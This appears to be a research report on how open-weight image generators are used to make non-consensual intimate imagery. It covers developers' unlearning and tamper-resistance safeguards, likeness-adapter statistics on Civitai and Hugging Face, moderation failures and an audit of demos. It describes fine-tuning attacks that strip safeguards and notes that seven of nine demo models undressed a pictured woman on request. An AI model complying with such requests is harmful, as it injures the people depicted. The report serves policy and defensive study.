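Developers have to filter training data before an expensive training run. They can also train a finished model a little further so that it stops producing certain content, which researchers call unlearning or concept erasure. Black Forest Labs uses both methods, filtering nudity and known CSAM from the training data and then fine-tuning the model in several rounds against prompts and uploaded photographs that could lead to NCII or CSAM.

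Black Forest Labs has published more about its safeguards than most companies. Cinder tested the five open-weight FLUX.2 models with about 3,800 prompts, including requests to undress the person in a photograph, and human reviewers classified the results. Black Forest Labs reports that the extra training removed 77 to 98% of the weaknesses found in earlier versions. It also reports that the released models had less than a tenth as many weaknesses as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The smallest models, which the company expects people to run at home most often, did best.

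Black Forest Labs commissioned these tests and published failure rates only relative to the worst model in the comparison, so outsiders can't tell how often any of the models failed. At the low end of the company's range, nearly a quarter of the weaknesses remained. Cinder tested prompts and photographs but not fine-tuning, which is the bigger gap for an open-weight model. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this and expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models, which is reasonable, but it has no measurement to support that expectation.

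Kamachee and colleagues describe most unlearning methods as brittle, because clever prompts or a small fine-tune can bring back part of what the developer suppressed. The network often seems to retain the content even after it stops appearing in the images.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, tried to remove those traces too. Their training alternates between two kinds of step. One is ordinary training on safe pictures, so that the model keeps its skills. The other uses harmful pictures and minimizes

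L = −‖ε − εθ(xₜ, t, c)‖² + β · Σⱼ ‖zⱼ − nⱼ‖²

The first term is the usual training error with its sign reversed, so the model gets worse at removing noise from harmful pictures. In the second, zⱼ is the output of the network's j-th layer for such a picture, and nⱼ is random noise with the same mean and variance. Pushing zⱼ toward nⱼ scrambles what the inner layers have learned about the content, so a later fine-tune has less to build on. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

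Abdalla and colleagues applied GIFT to Stable Diffusion 1.5, then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on pornography. They examined the images after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 training steps. A model protected by ordinary concept erasure soon produced explicit images again. An earlier defence called IMMA resisted the attack but damaged the model's ability to learn harmless subjects. The GIFT model produced noise or failed images when asked for sexual content and could still learn harmless subjects.

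The claim that GIFT resists up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning rests on this result. The test ended at 2,500 steps, so the true limit could be higher, but 2,500 is not many. The LoRA fine-tune that Creţu and colleagues used ran for 5,000 steps, on more pictures than the 40 that Abdalla and colleagues divided between defence and attack. GIFT was less effective at blocking a painter's style. It blocked Van Gogh's completely for about 600 steps. After that, the model began to copy its training pictures, although it still could not paint a cat in his style.

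Abdalla and colleagues immunised a model with a 2022 design against one concept at a time, and they state that GIFT does not guarantee full immunity. Ordinary users may lose some image quality where safe and unsafe pictures look alike, which for nudity might include swimwear and classical painting. In the earlier formula, GIFT raises t₁ by an unknown amount, and nobody has shown that it brings t₁ close to the cost of training a new model.

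Tamper resistance also conflicts with one of the main reasons for publishing weights, which is to let others fine-tune them. Black Forest Labs recommends the undistilled versions of FLUX.2 klein for fine-tuning and LoRA training. Its *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced an open-weight model in October that has a base version built for fine-tuning and supports LoRA training from the first day. A safeguard that made all further training difficult would ruin such a product. Developers need one that blocks only harmful training, and GIFT's results are a small sign that this may be possible.

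### Testing under fine-tuning and release in stages

Before releasing a model, a developer can test how well its safeguards survive modification by attacking them with fine-tuning. The only effect on users may be a delay in release. The test does not directly prevent abuse, but it shows the developer roughly how large t₁ is while there is still time to change the model or keep the weights private. To test safeguards against CSAM, the developer would have to use a harmless substitute, as Creţu and colleagues did.

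None of the developers of the ten video models reported such a test. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences for all ten and found very little on NCII of any kind:

- Five licences mention it, in anything from a sentence to two sections.
- Only the Wan report mentions filtering sexual content from the training data.
- Only the developers of Cosmos describe testing for sexual content and CSAM before release.
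- None mentions unlearning, other safety training against sexual content, or release in stages.

Kamachee and colleagues also wrote to every developer. Only the makers of CogVideoX replied, saying they had done some filtering and testing but giving no details. The researchers read only English documents, and a developer may do more than it reports. Still, outsiders cannot learn which safeguards work if developers do not disclose which ones they used. The uncertainty about Wan's filter is a direct result of this lack of disclosure.

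With a staged release, the developer offers the model on its own servers first and publishes the weights later. In the meantime, it can see what people ask for, notice forms of misuse that its testers missed, and train the model against them, so that the published weights include those fixes. Researchers and small firms have to wait for the weights, and running a hosted service first is a burden for a small developer.

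Black Forest Labs released its FLUX 3 models in roughly this order. gen-ai.news' *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 3 Image with multi-step editing* (2026) reported the launch on 2 October 2026, with open weights to follow within weeks. The company released the smaller Klein version on 15 October. Two weeks is a short time to discover how people misuse a model. Companies also have commercial reasons to start with a paid service, so the order alone is not evidence of a safety review. The risks are higher than in 2022 because Klein can edit photographs, accepts up to ten reference images and runs on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

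A developer can also share weights without publishing them. In *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), Black Forest Labs offers its December model through its own service and lets businesses license FLUX weights, fine-tune them and run them on their own machines. The developer then knows who holds the weights and can enforce a contract against a customer who misuses them. But hobbyists and most academics lose the freedom that open weights gave them, and if a customer's copy leaks, the developer can't recall it, just as it couldn't recall weights it had published.

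## What model-sharing hubs host and who uploads it

Hawkins and colleagues report that Hugging Face, a general-purpose hub, held over 1.2 million models in early 2025, about 50,000 of them text-to-image models. Civitai, which works more like a social network, had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month in November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026).

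404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. The large counts of likeness models on these hubs all predate that ban, so they are not current figures.

### How an upload finds its users

An uploader gives Civitai the model file, a title, a description, sample pictures and searchable tags such as "anime" or "woman". Software and human reviewers rate each picture on a five-step scale from PG to XXX. The model's page shows its downloads and upvotes. The site also had a leaderboard for people who made celebrity models. Visitors can download the model or run it on the site with Civitai's own generator. Users vote on which models the generator should feature. Posted pictures can include a record of the model and settings used to make them, so a popular picture also advertises the model.

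Civitai has its own currency, Buzz, which costs $1 per 1,000. Users can tip uploaders in Buzz or post a "bounty", an offer of Buzz for a model or picture they want.

In a 2026 study in *Big Data & Society*, Wagner and Cetinic argue that this design rewards whatever attracts attention, and that sexual content attracts attention on Civitai. They examined more than 230,000 models and the records of over 40 million pictures. The share of pictures with an NSFW rating rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. They seem to count every rating above PG as NSFW, including those for revealing clothes and light gore, so the 80% doesn't measure pornography alone. Tips and rankings also may not have caused the rise, since people who wanted sexual pictures may simply have gathered on a site that allowed them. A 2024 study by Wei and colleagues, the first large one of Civitai, supports the argument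 more directly. It covered 87,000 models and 2 million pictures, and found that makers of abusive content often became more prominent on the site.

### Two counts of likeness models

Hawkins and colleagues collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". The 34,439 models had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and 80% were LoRA adapters. The first appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened. Monthly uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 that December.

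Wagner and Cetinic used a different label, a "person of interest" flag in Civitai's records. They found 33,804 likeness adapters in January 2025, or 15% of all adapters on the site. The two totals are close enough to support each other. However, both labels may depend on what uploaders chose to declare. If so, both totals leave out the same undeclared models.

The average celebrity model had about 430 downloads. The 100 most popular had 1.4 million between them, less than a tenth of the total, so demand was spread over thousands of models. If Civitai had removed only those 100, it would still have hosted the models that accounted for more than 90% of downloads.

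Because tags can be wrong, Hawkins and colleagues also labelled a smaller sample by hand. They took text-to-image models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name, dropped those with few downloads, and kept only LoRA adapters on Civitai, which left 15,349 models. They used each model's name and description to judge whether it was meant to depict an identifiable person, and did not generate any images.

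| Family and hub | Models checked | Likeness models | Share of models | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 | 11% | 8.5% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 | 14% | 3.3% |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% | 21% |

Hugging Face reports monthly downloads and Civitai reports lifetime downloads, so the last column can't be used to compare the hubs. Within each row, likeness models make up a smaller share of downloads than of models, so counting models makes likeness models look somewhat more popular than they were. A likeness model interests only people who want pictures of that person, while a painting style can be useful to anyone.

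Among the Flux adapters that users added to Civitai in December 2024, 44.3% were likeness models. This figure covers only adapters that named Flux in their titles and had at least 250 downloads. Adapters from that month had little time to reach 250 downloads, so the figure describes those that became popular quickly.

The sample also contains only 1,884 likeness models from Civitai, compared with 34,439 in the tag count. Most of the rest must have had too few downloads or names that didn't mention the base model. When Flux was new, most existing adapters were for Stable Diffusion, so people uploading Flux adapters had more reason to name the base model in the title. The 35% for Flux is therefore probably a better estimate than the 11% for Stable Diffusion, and the gap between them may partly reflect naming habits.

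### From downloads to sexual images

Download counts don't show how many images people make with a likeness model. Someone may download one and never open it, or use it to make thousands of pictures at home. The hub can track only the images that users generate on its own machines or choose to post.

Not every likeness model serves a sexual purpose. Of the celebrity models, 14.5% carried the tag "sexy", 0.2% "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw". But Civitai already prohibited sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to leave such tags off. The tag "sexy" is also common across the site, and Wagner and Cetinic found it on 21% of all models tagged "woman", a higher rate than among the celebrity models. The share of celebrity models meant for sexual use could therefore be higher or lower than 14.5%.

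In the hand-labelled sample, 257 models, or about 12% of the likeness models, also counted as sexual, usually because the person depicted worked in pornography. Many of the others could be used to make sexual images when combined with a sexual checkpoint or adapter, and a single sexual adapter can be used for pictures of thousands of different women. One of the 30 most downloaded adapters of any kind on Civitai referred to undressing people in its title. It had about 363,000 downloads, as many as about 840 average celebrity models combined.

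Wagner and Cetinic also examined the training-picture captions that some adapter files keep, which usually come from automatic tagging software. Among the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai, about half of those with readable captions had at least one sexual term in them, and 5.6% had terms that typically refer to sexualised minors. Taggers can mislabel harmless pictures, and the most common ones take their vocabulary from an anime picture site with many explicit labels. The captions are still useful evidence because uploaders do not write them for visitors to see.

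### The people depicted

In the hand-labelled sample, 96% of the likeness models depict women. Hawkins and colleagues report 2,083 such models, although their counts for the two families add up to 2,081; the percentage is the same with either total. Models of women also received 98% of the Civitai downloads. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 97 depict a woman, one depicts a man and two depict mixed groups.

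Using software, Wagner and Cetinic found roughly six women for every man in a sample of about 40,000 pictures on Civitai. Among the hand-labelled likeness models, the ratio is about 27 to one, so the general predominance of women on the site explains only part of the imbalance in these models.

Of the top 100 models, 46 depicted women in film and television, 25 depicted musicians, 14 depicted performers in pornography and 13 depicted internet personalities. The "Celebrity" tag also covered far less famous people. More than 1,100 of the models had a tag for Instagram, 504 for YouTube, 317 for Twitch and 287 for TikTok. One model depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

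Wagner and Cetinic tried to count the people the models depict. They extracted names from the filenames and used three language models to identify each person. They kept a result only if at least two language models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender, and then merged duplicates. This left 8,243 people, most often from the United States, Britain and Japan. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by pornographic performers among women and public figures among men.

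A language model can recognise only people with some public record, so this method would discard a likeness model of a classmate or a former partner. The tag count would probably miss it too, since few uploaders would tag a classmate as a celebrity. Someone who makes such a model may also have no reason to upload it. The hub figures therefore provide a good deal of information about famous and semi-public women, but very little about private individuals.

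### A few prolific uploaders and many occasional ones

The 34,439 celebrity models came from 2,804 accounts, an average of 12 each. One account uploaded 975 models, while 1,397 accounts uploaded only one each.

| Accounts | Number | Celebrity models | Share of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account with 975 models | 1 | 975 | 3% |
| All others with more than one | 1,406 | 32,067 | 93% |
| Accounts with one model | 1,397 | 1,397 | 4% |

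Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning users as one way to slow the supply. This is sensible but limited, because the models are spread across many accounts. Closing the largest account would have affected 3% of the models, and reaching 96% would have meant closing all 1,407 accounts with more than one model.

The table gives only a total for the accounts in the middle row, so it doesn't show how many accounts uploaded half the models. If those in the middle row all uploaded about the same number, roughly 23 each, the hub would have to close about 700 accounts to cover half the models. If several others came close to 975, closing as few as 18 might be enough. The number matters a great deal in deciding whether account bans are worth the effort, and a hub can find it in its own records.

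A ban also stops an uploader only until they open another account, and it doesn't remove models that people have already downloaded. Losing an account may temporarily slow a prolific uploader who has built up skill or a collection of training photographs. But the 1,397 people who uploaded a single model have little to lose, and a hub would not have noticed a pattern in their behaviour before that upload.

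### Paid requests

Bounties show what people wanted but could not find or make themselves. A requester describes the item, adds example pictures, sets a deadline and offers Buzz to one or more winners. Other users then submit entries. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 such requests from October 2023 to January 2025, and 84% of them had ended in an award.

Users requested LoRA adapters about twice as often as finished images (2,984 requests to 1,475). An adapter can produce any number of images, and users can pass it to one another, so a single payment may add a permanent tool to the hub.

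Ghosh and colleagues classed 48% of requests as NSFW, meaning that either an example picture was rated R or above or the text asked for adult material. The weekly share passed half in September 2024 and kept rising. Only 323 requests, about 7%, were for real people. Of these, 289 were for women and 31 for men, and actors were again the largest group. According to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn, authorities stepping in*, 86% of the requests for real people involved LoRA adapters.

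Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly NSFW. This may be an undercount, because the language model used to sort the requests would not process highly explicit pictures. For requests with an adult rating, the researchers could give it only the titles and descriptions, so they would have missed a person who appeared only in the example pictures. Civitai had also banned requests for real people in August 2024, so some requesters may have disguised their requests or gone elsewhere.

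In four cases, the requester claimed that the person was themselves or their spouse. One made this claim only after other users questioned the ethics of the request. The site had no way for those users to check the claim or for the person in the pictures to confirm it.

To compare how unevenly people used the system, Ghosh and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure better known from studies of income. If xᵢ is the number of requests from user i, and there are n users, then

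G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n · Σᵢ xᵢ)

G is 0 if everyone posts the same number and approaches 1 if one person posts nearly all of them. It was 0.45 for requests for real people, 0.41 for requests that were not NSFW and 0.37 for NSFW ones. The most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of the requests for real people. For uploaders of celebrity models, G was at least 0.47, the value if the 1,406 accounts in the middle of the earlier table all uploaded the same number. Uploads of celebrity models were therefore at least slightly more concentrated than paid requests, though neither came mainly from a tiny group.

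Rewards were small, averaging about $6 for NSFW requests and $5.30 for the rest, and totaled about $27,000 over more than 15 months. Comments under the requests suggest that some people also paid outside the system, so these are minimum figures. Hawkins and colleagues found that celebrity models had received almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, worth roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model.

### Why people make them

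The uploaders probably did not keep uploading for four cents a model. Some may have earned more from private commissions, which hub data do not show, but interviews with people who make sexual content with AI suggest other motives as well. Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 of these people between April and August 2025 for *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*. Most made images, and 16 had built their own setup, often by combining open-weight models with adapters. Seven used ready-made apps for images, and four took commissions.

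Many said they were satisfying a sexual interest that existing pornography did not cater to. Others cared more about art, money or the technical challenge, or wanted to be around people who could teach them. Some had joined communities for sexual AI content because the most skilled and helpful people were there. Eleven had coded before, but only three had any formal education in AI.

Mink and colleagues recruited mainly in communities whose rules forbid NCII, but three participants disclosed in interviews that they had made it. None of the three had mentioned this in the screening survey, and one later retracted the disclosure. Their targets included celebrities, strangers and people they knew, and their methods ranged from nudify services and face-swapping to fine-tuning. They gave sexual gratification, boredom, status in a community and payment as reasons, and some argued that they were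 harming nobody.

Three interviewees are too few to show how common each motive is, and the most committed abusers probably would not volunteer for an interview. Still, the interviewees' accounts suggest that a hub's rankings could motivate people even when its tips are worth almost nothing. They also show that communities with rules against NCII can include people who make it.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) examines how newcomers learn, using 282,154 comments from an anonymous forum where people make and trade NCII. The study's software found 17,702 requests for pictures, only 62 of which were met in a reply. The software misses some replies, but it seems clear that requests are seldom met. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that this encourages people to learn to make their own pictures or to turn to an app.

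Seventy-one users who posted under a name began sharing generated content after taking part in other ways. Of these, 40 had already exchanged messages with someone who shared guides or answered technical questions. Medeiros and colleagues present these teachers as a promising target for intervention. The figure would be more persuasive if compared with the rate among users who never began posting generated content, because active forum members are likely to talk to teachers anyway.

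### After the 2025 ban

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) wrote in a note dated 27 May 2025 in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* that Civitai's new policy would remove all 35,000 models they had studied. Nobody appears to have repeated their count or Wagner and Cetinic's since then, and the later evidence covers narrower questions.

In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* described a group with hundreds of members that was downloading models from Civitai and re-uploading them to Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues had found only 197 likeness models on Hugging Face in their hand-labelled sample. That sample left out models with few downloads, so its count is not strictly comparable with 404 Media's 5,000, but a difference this large is hard to explain by that filter alone. The 5,000 models would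 equal about 15% of the celebrity models that Civitai had held.

A year later, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) described another investigation of the hub. That investigation examined whether models would produce sexual deepfakes, not how many likeness models the hub held. Requests for real people and the responses to them were still visible on Civitai in early 2026, according to Biometric Update.

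Medeiros and colleagues collected forum comments from June to November 2025, after the ban. Guides on the forum linked to 156 adapters, shared directly between people's computers, that depicted 141 famous women and no men. Mentions of models, adapters and other tools rose briefly in July and August. The researchers suggest that the ban may have pushed some sharing onto the forum, but they have no data from before the ban for comparison.

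*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) followed links from a similar community and found 4,216 models that were still available, 1,451 of which their publishers described as NSFW. On one site that shared such models, 99.6% of the models had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and the original hub had deleted 63% at least once. People could therefore still download many models after a hub had taken them down. The 63% is not the share of deletions that fail, because a study of working links cannot include models that vanished completely.

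## How hubs moderate models and browser demos

Before a hub deletes a model, somebody has to decide that it breaks the rules. Social media moderators have long made such decisions about pictures by looking at a picture and comparing it with the rules. This works less well for a model, which can generate far more pictures than anyone could review.

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) argues that models are hard to moderate because they are both content and tools. As content, a model may already hold something objectionable, such as a woman's likeness or traces of illegal training pictures. As a tool, it can be used in many ways, and the harm depends on what people do with it. One of the paper's cases is GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber fine-tuned in 2022 on posts from a message board known for racist abuse. Hugging Face first restricted access to it and then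 blocked downloads entirely. That decision was fairly easy because the name and training data showed what the model would write. A moderator has much less information for judging a likeness adapter trained on ordinary portraits.

### What a hub can inspect

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Name, tags and description | The purpose the uploader states | Any purpose the uploader leaves out |
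| Sample pictures | What the uploader chose to display | Everything else the model can draw |
| File fingerprint | Whether the file is identical to one the hub has removed | New or altered files |
| Code of a hosted demo | Whether its author added a filter | Safeguards in the weights or on another company's server |
| Test outputs | How the model responds to a particular request | Requests nobody tried, and combinations with other files |

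Test outputs are the most direct evidence of what a model does, but a hub can't always obtain them. It can test an editing model on a picture of a woman who doesn't exist. But a likeness adapter draws only a specific real person, so a moderator who checks whether it produces nudes may create non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of that person. If the person is a child, the test itself would be a crime in many countries.

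Moderators reviewing adapters therefore depend heavily on what uploaders write and display, and uploaders can change both. In July 2026 Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, a research group, told WIRED that Hugging Face still had dozens of models naming real people. The models' sample pictures were suggestive but contained no nudity. Shultz suspected that the uploaders had realised nudity might attract moderators' attention.

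Even a perfect test of outputs wouldn't show whether the person depicted had consented. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the harm of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) depends on consent, whereas most research on deepfakes is about telling synthetic pictures from authentic ones. Of the 39 highly cited papers on deepfake defences they examined, 34 did not mention NCII, five mentioned it in passing, and none presented a defence designed for it. A detector of synthetic pictures is of little use to a hub for image generators, because it would flag a generated landscape as well as a fake nude.

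### Written rules and the takedown record

Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without explicit consent or used to harass someone, and any sexual content involving minors. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai went further and banned all models of real people.

Under Civitai's ban, a moderator now only has to recognise that a model depicts a real person. Hugging Face's rule on sexual content also requires moderators to decide whether the model is meant for sexual pictures and whether the person agreed. Civitai's ban is easier to apply, but it also removes harmless models, such as ones made for satire.

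Hugging Face has sometimes read its own terms more broadly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing. A co-founder justified one removal partly by saying that the terms prohibit impersonation without consent. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. If the terms prohibit all such impersonation, nearly every celebrity adapter on the site violates them.

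The company has also been slow to act on models that clearly violate the narrower rule. The likeness models that users had re-uploaded from Civitai were still online more than a week after 404 Media reported on them in July 2025. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described dozens of adapters whose filenames stated a pornographic purpose. Another model, online for almost five months, sexualised a teenage-looking version of an actress. Transformer sent Hugging Face the address of every model it had reviewed. The company removed only some of them and did not ban the few prolific uploaders. A spokeswoman said that its team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it.

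Eleven months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described a user with more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of politicians and other public figures. The filenames again showed what the adapters were for. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts, though some or all of their files were gone, including the model of the teenage-looking actress.

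A simple search of filenames would have found most of the adapters, so the difficulty of judging models doesn't excuse these failures. But journalists report on what a hub has missed, not on models that moderators deleted within an hour. Hubs evidently do remove many models without publicity, since they had at some point deleted 63% of those that researchers traced on an outside site. The public record therefore shows that enforcement has gaps, but not how large they are.

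Both companies have made more specific promises about child safety. Civitai agreed in April 2024 to follow a set of principles promoted by Thorn, a child-protection charity, and to report progress every three months, according to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*. Hugging Face changed its terms in 2025 after warnings from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Uploaders must now take steps to prevent people from using their models to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce these terms when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars if it doesn't. The change does not cover sexual images of adults, so it would not have applied to most of the adapters that Transformer found in 2026.

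### An audit of browser demos

A hub has much more control over a demo that runs on its own machines than over a model that people download. For a demo, the hub could refuse a request or check the image before the visitor sees it, as OpenAI could with DALL-E 2.

In July 2026, Hugging Face had about 1.5 million demos, which it calls Spaces. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates technology companies, tested what protection they offered. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports the results of a code review, a test of models and an experiment with decoy demos.

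The code review drew on the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. It used a language model to analyze the source code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Only 3%, or about 15, checked the finished picture, usually with the free classifier that comes with Stable Diffusion. None checked the visitor's prompt or photograph.

The researchers don't report how often the language model misread the code. The most-liked demos aren't necessarily the most used, and the review left out private and gated ones. It also couldn't detect safeguards inside a model's weights, such as those Black Forest Labs trains into its models. A demo with no filter might still be fairly safe if its underlying model didn't generate nude images when asked.

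Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind the nine highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and one plainly worded request to make her topless, and did not try to get around refusals. Seven of the nine models complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests of this kind, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

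Nine models are too few to estimate how many of the hub's editing models would comply, and any one of them might give a different result with another picture. But the test showed that some of the hub's most prominent tools would undress a person on request.

WIRED reported that most of these tools were described as general image editors, so nothing in their descriptions would alert a moderator. Visitors didn't need a fine-tune, so a hub that deleted every likeness adapter and every openly sexual model would still offer a free way to make NCII.

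### What visitors asked the decoys to do

To find out how people use such demos, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces that looked like ordinary editors. Each Space told visitors not to submit personal information or pictures they had no rights to, then recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week the Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Software labelled the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

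| Requests to the decoys | Share as reported | Share of all requests | Number (worked out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all | 73% | about 789 |
| Seeking to sexualise the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 61% | about 655 |
| Aimed at an apparent minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 4.9% | about 53 |
| Showing a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all | 3.6% | about 39 |

Women made up 95% of the people whom visitors wanted to sexualise. The mundane requests included removing backgrounds and restoring old pictures.

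Labelling errors are unlikely to overturn the main result. To bring the sexual share down to half, about 250 of the 789 requests labelled sexual, or nearly one in three, would have to be harmless. The figure for minors is much more sensitive to such errors because it rests on about 53 requests and on software's judgment of age. If the software mistook adults for children in only 3% of the other sexual requests, that would account for about 22 of the 53. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), also from AI Forensics, gives a slightly lower figure of "up to 4.5%" of requests, compared with the 4.9% that follows from the original report.

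Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise the decoys as sexual. The share is probably higher on demos that are advertised that way, but it may be lower on ordinary editing demos. People who want to remove a background can choose from many well-known tools, while someone whose request ChatGPT has refused has a reason to try an unfamiliar one. Visitors who got an error message may also have reworded their request and tried again. To protect privacy, the researchers kept no record of accounts or addresses, so they could not count the people behind the 1,081 requests.

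The number of victims is even less certain, because nobody knows how many of the pictures showed real people. Some visitors may have uploaded pictures of AI-generated women or, in a few cases, of themselves. The 61% is therefore closer to an upper bound on the share of attempted NCII in this sample than to an estimate.

The experiment still gives some information about private individuals, who are mostly absent from counts of likeness models. More than 96% of requests to the decoys involved no recognisable public figure. If many of the pictures in those requests were real, private individuals are most at risk from editing demos.

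### How Hugging Face responded

AI Forensics sent Hugging Face its findings before publishing them on 28 July 2026 and took some of the company's feedback into account. In its first article, WIRED reported no answer from the company to its many questions about moderation. Some pages promoting nudify services disappeared after WIRED contacted the company, but WIRED could not tell whether its inquiry was the reason. Bouchaud and Semenzin had found pages that compared such services on price and on how well they preserved a victim's face. These pages are ordinary text, so a hub can moderate them as any website would.

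Two days later, US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue. According to her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards adopted by some developers of editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It had also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

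Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried, and what had stopped it. She also asked how demos were reviewed before they became public, how many the company had identified as capable of making NCII, how many it had removed, and how a person shown in such an image could report the tool. The answers would fill much of the gap in the public record. Her deadline was 20 August 2026, but Hugging Face does not appear to have published a reply. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in the same week, France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online.

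Later evidence about a different kind of model suggests that enforcement remained uneven. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) looked in November at language models whose safeguards people had removed. In October Hugging Face had removed one that its uploader openly marketed for cyberattacks, but it left others with similar marketing online and did not explain the difference. The company prohibits models designed for such attacks, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for any particular use. Stokel-Walker argues that how Hugging Face follows its own policy is a more pressing question now that Nvidia has bought the company.

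### Testing and filtering demos

Paul Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face could "easily filter" what goes into and comes out of a demo, which is hard to reconcile with the company's reported statement. The company has a point, because a Space can run almost any program and no single filter would work for all of them. However, Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces use the Gradio software framework, which Hugging Face has owned since 2021. A filter built into Gradio could cover most of the demos that matter for NCII.

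In August 2026, Bouchaud and Faddoul described a prototype that finds such demos automatically. It relies on the fact that most Gradio demos accept requests from other programs as well as from visitors. The prototype looks for demos that return a sexual picture of the same person who appears in the original. If x is the original, y is the returned picture and f turns a face into a list of numbers, a standard way to measure the resemblance is

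sim(x, y) = f(x) · f(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(y)‖)

which is close to 1 when the two faces match. With s(y) as a score for sexual content, a test of this kind flags a demo when

sim(x, y) ≥ τ and s(y) ≥ σ

where τ and σ are thresholds that the tester chooses. The face comparison matters because a demo that replaces the woman in the photograph with an invented nude has not made an intimate image of her.

Bouchaud and Faddoul report that the prototype found multiple demos that could undress people, but they give neither a number nor an error rate. They acknowledge that the threshold for resemblance is arbitrary. A nudity detector also misses some abuse, since several visitors to the decoys wanted to humiliate a woman sexually while leaving her clothed. The test can't catch a demo that draws a celebrity from a name alone, because there is no original image to compare the result with. A hub could add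 software that recognises famous faces to help with this.

If seven of the nine leading editing models comply with a plain request, a hub that deleted every failing demo would remove most of the popular editors, including for people who only want to restore a family photograph. A more proportionate rule would require each demo to run the same check on every picture it makes and withhold any picture that fails. The hub could repeat its own test from time to time, since an owner can change a demo after it passes. The filter would also block adults who want nude pictures of themselves, but that seems a small loss on a free public website.

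### Judging a file without running it

None of this helps with downloaded models, which people run on their own computers. If a model may have learned from CSAM, a hub can't lawfully look at its outputs. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (Budd, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to judge such a model without generating any images. The framework combines several kinds of evidence, including the model's parameters and the path it follows while generating, and allows for the possibility that whoever modified the model disguised the words that trigger illegal images. The paper calls the framework promising but leaves controlled experiments to future work, so its accuracy is still unknown.

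Even if the framework works, it will find only some of the relevant files. It looks for signs of illegal training pictures, but a typical likeness adapter is trained on ordinary portraits. To judge such an adapter, a hub needs to know whom it depicts and whether that person agreed.

### Gates, consent and fingerprints

A hub can restrict who downloads a model. On Hugging Face, uploaders can require visitors to log in, accept conditions or wait for approval. This gives responsible developers some control, but an uploader who wants to spread an abusive adapter is unlikely to restrict access. Transformer found that none of the adapters depicting political figures had even an age check. It is more useful for the hub to restrict access itself, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan, because the uploader cannot remove the restriction. Requiring visitors only to tick a box offers no protection, but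 a record of who downloaded the file may deter casual users and help investigators. Such restrictions also take up researchers' time and reduce their privacy.

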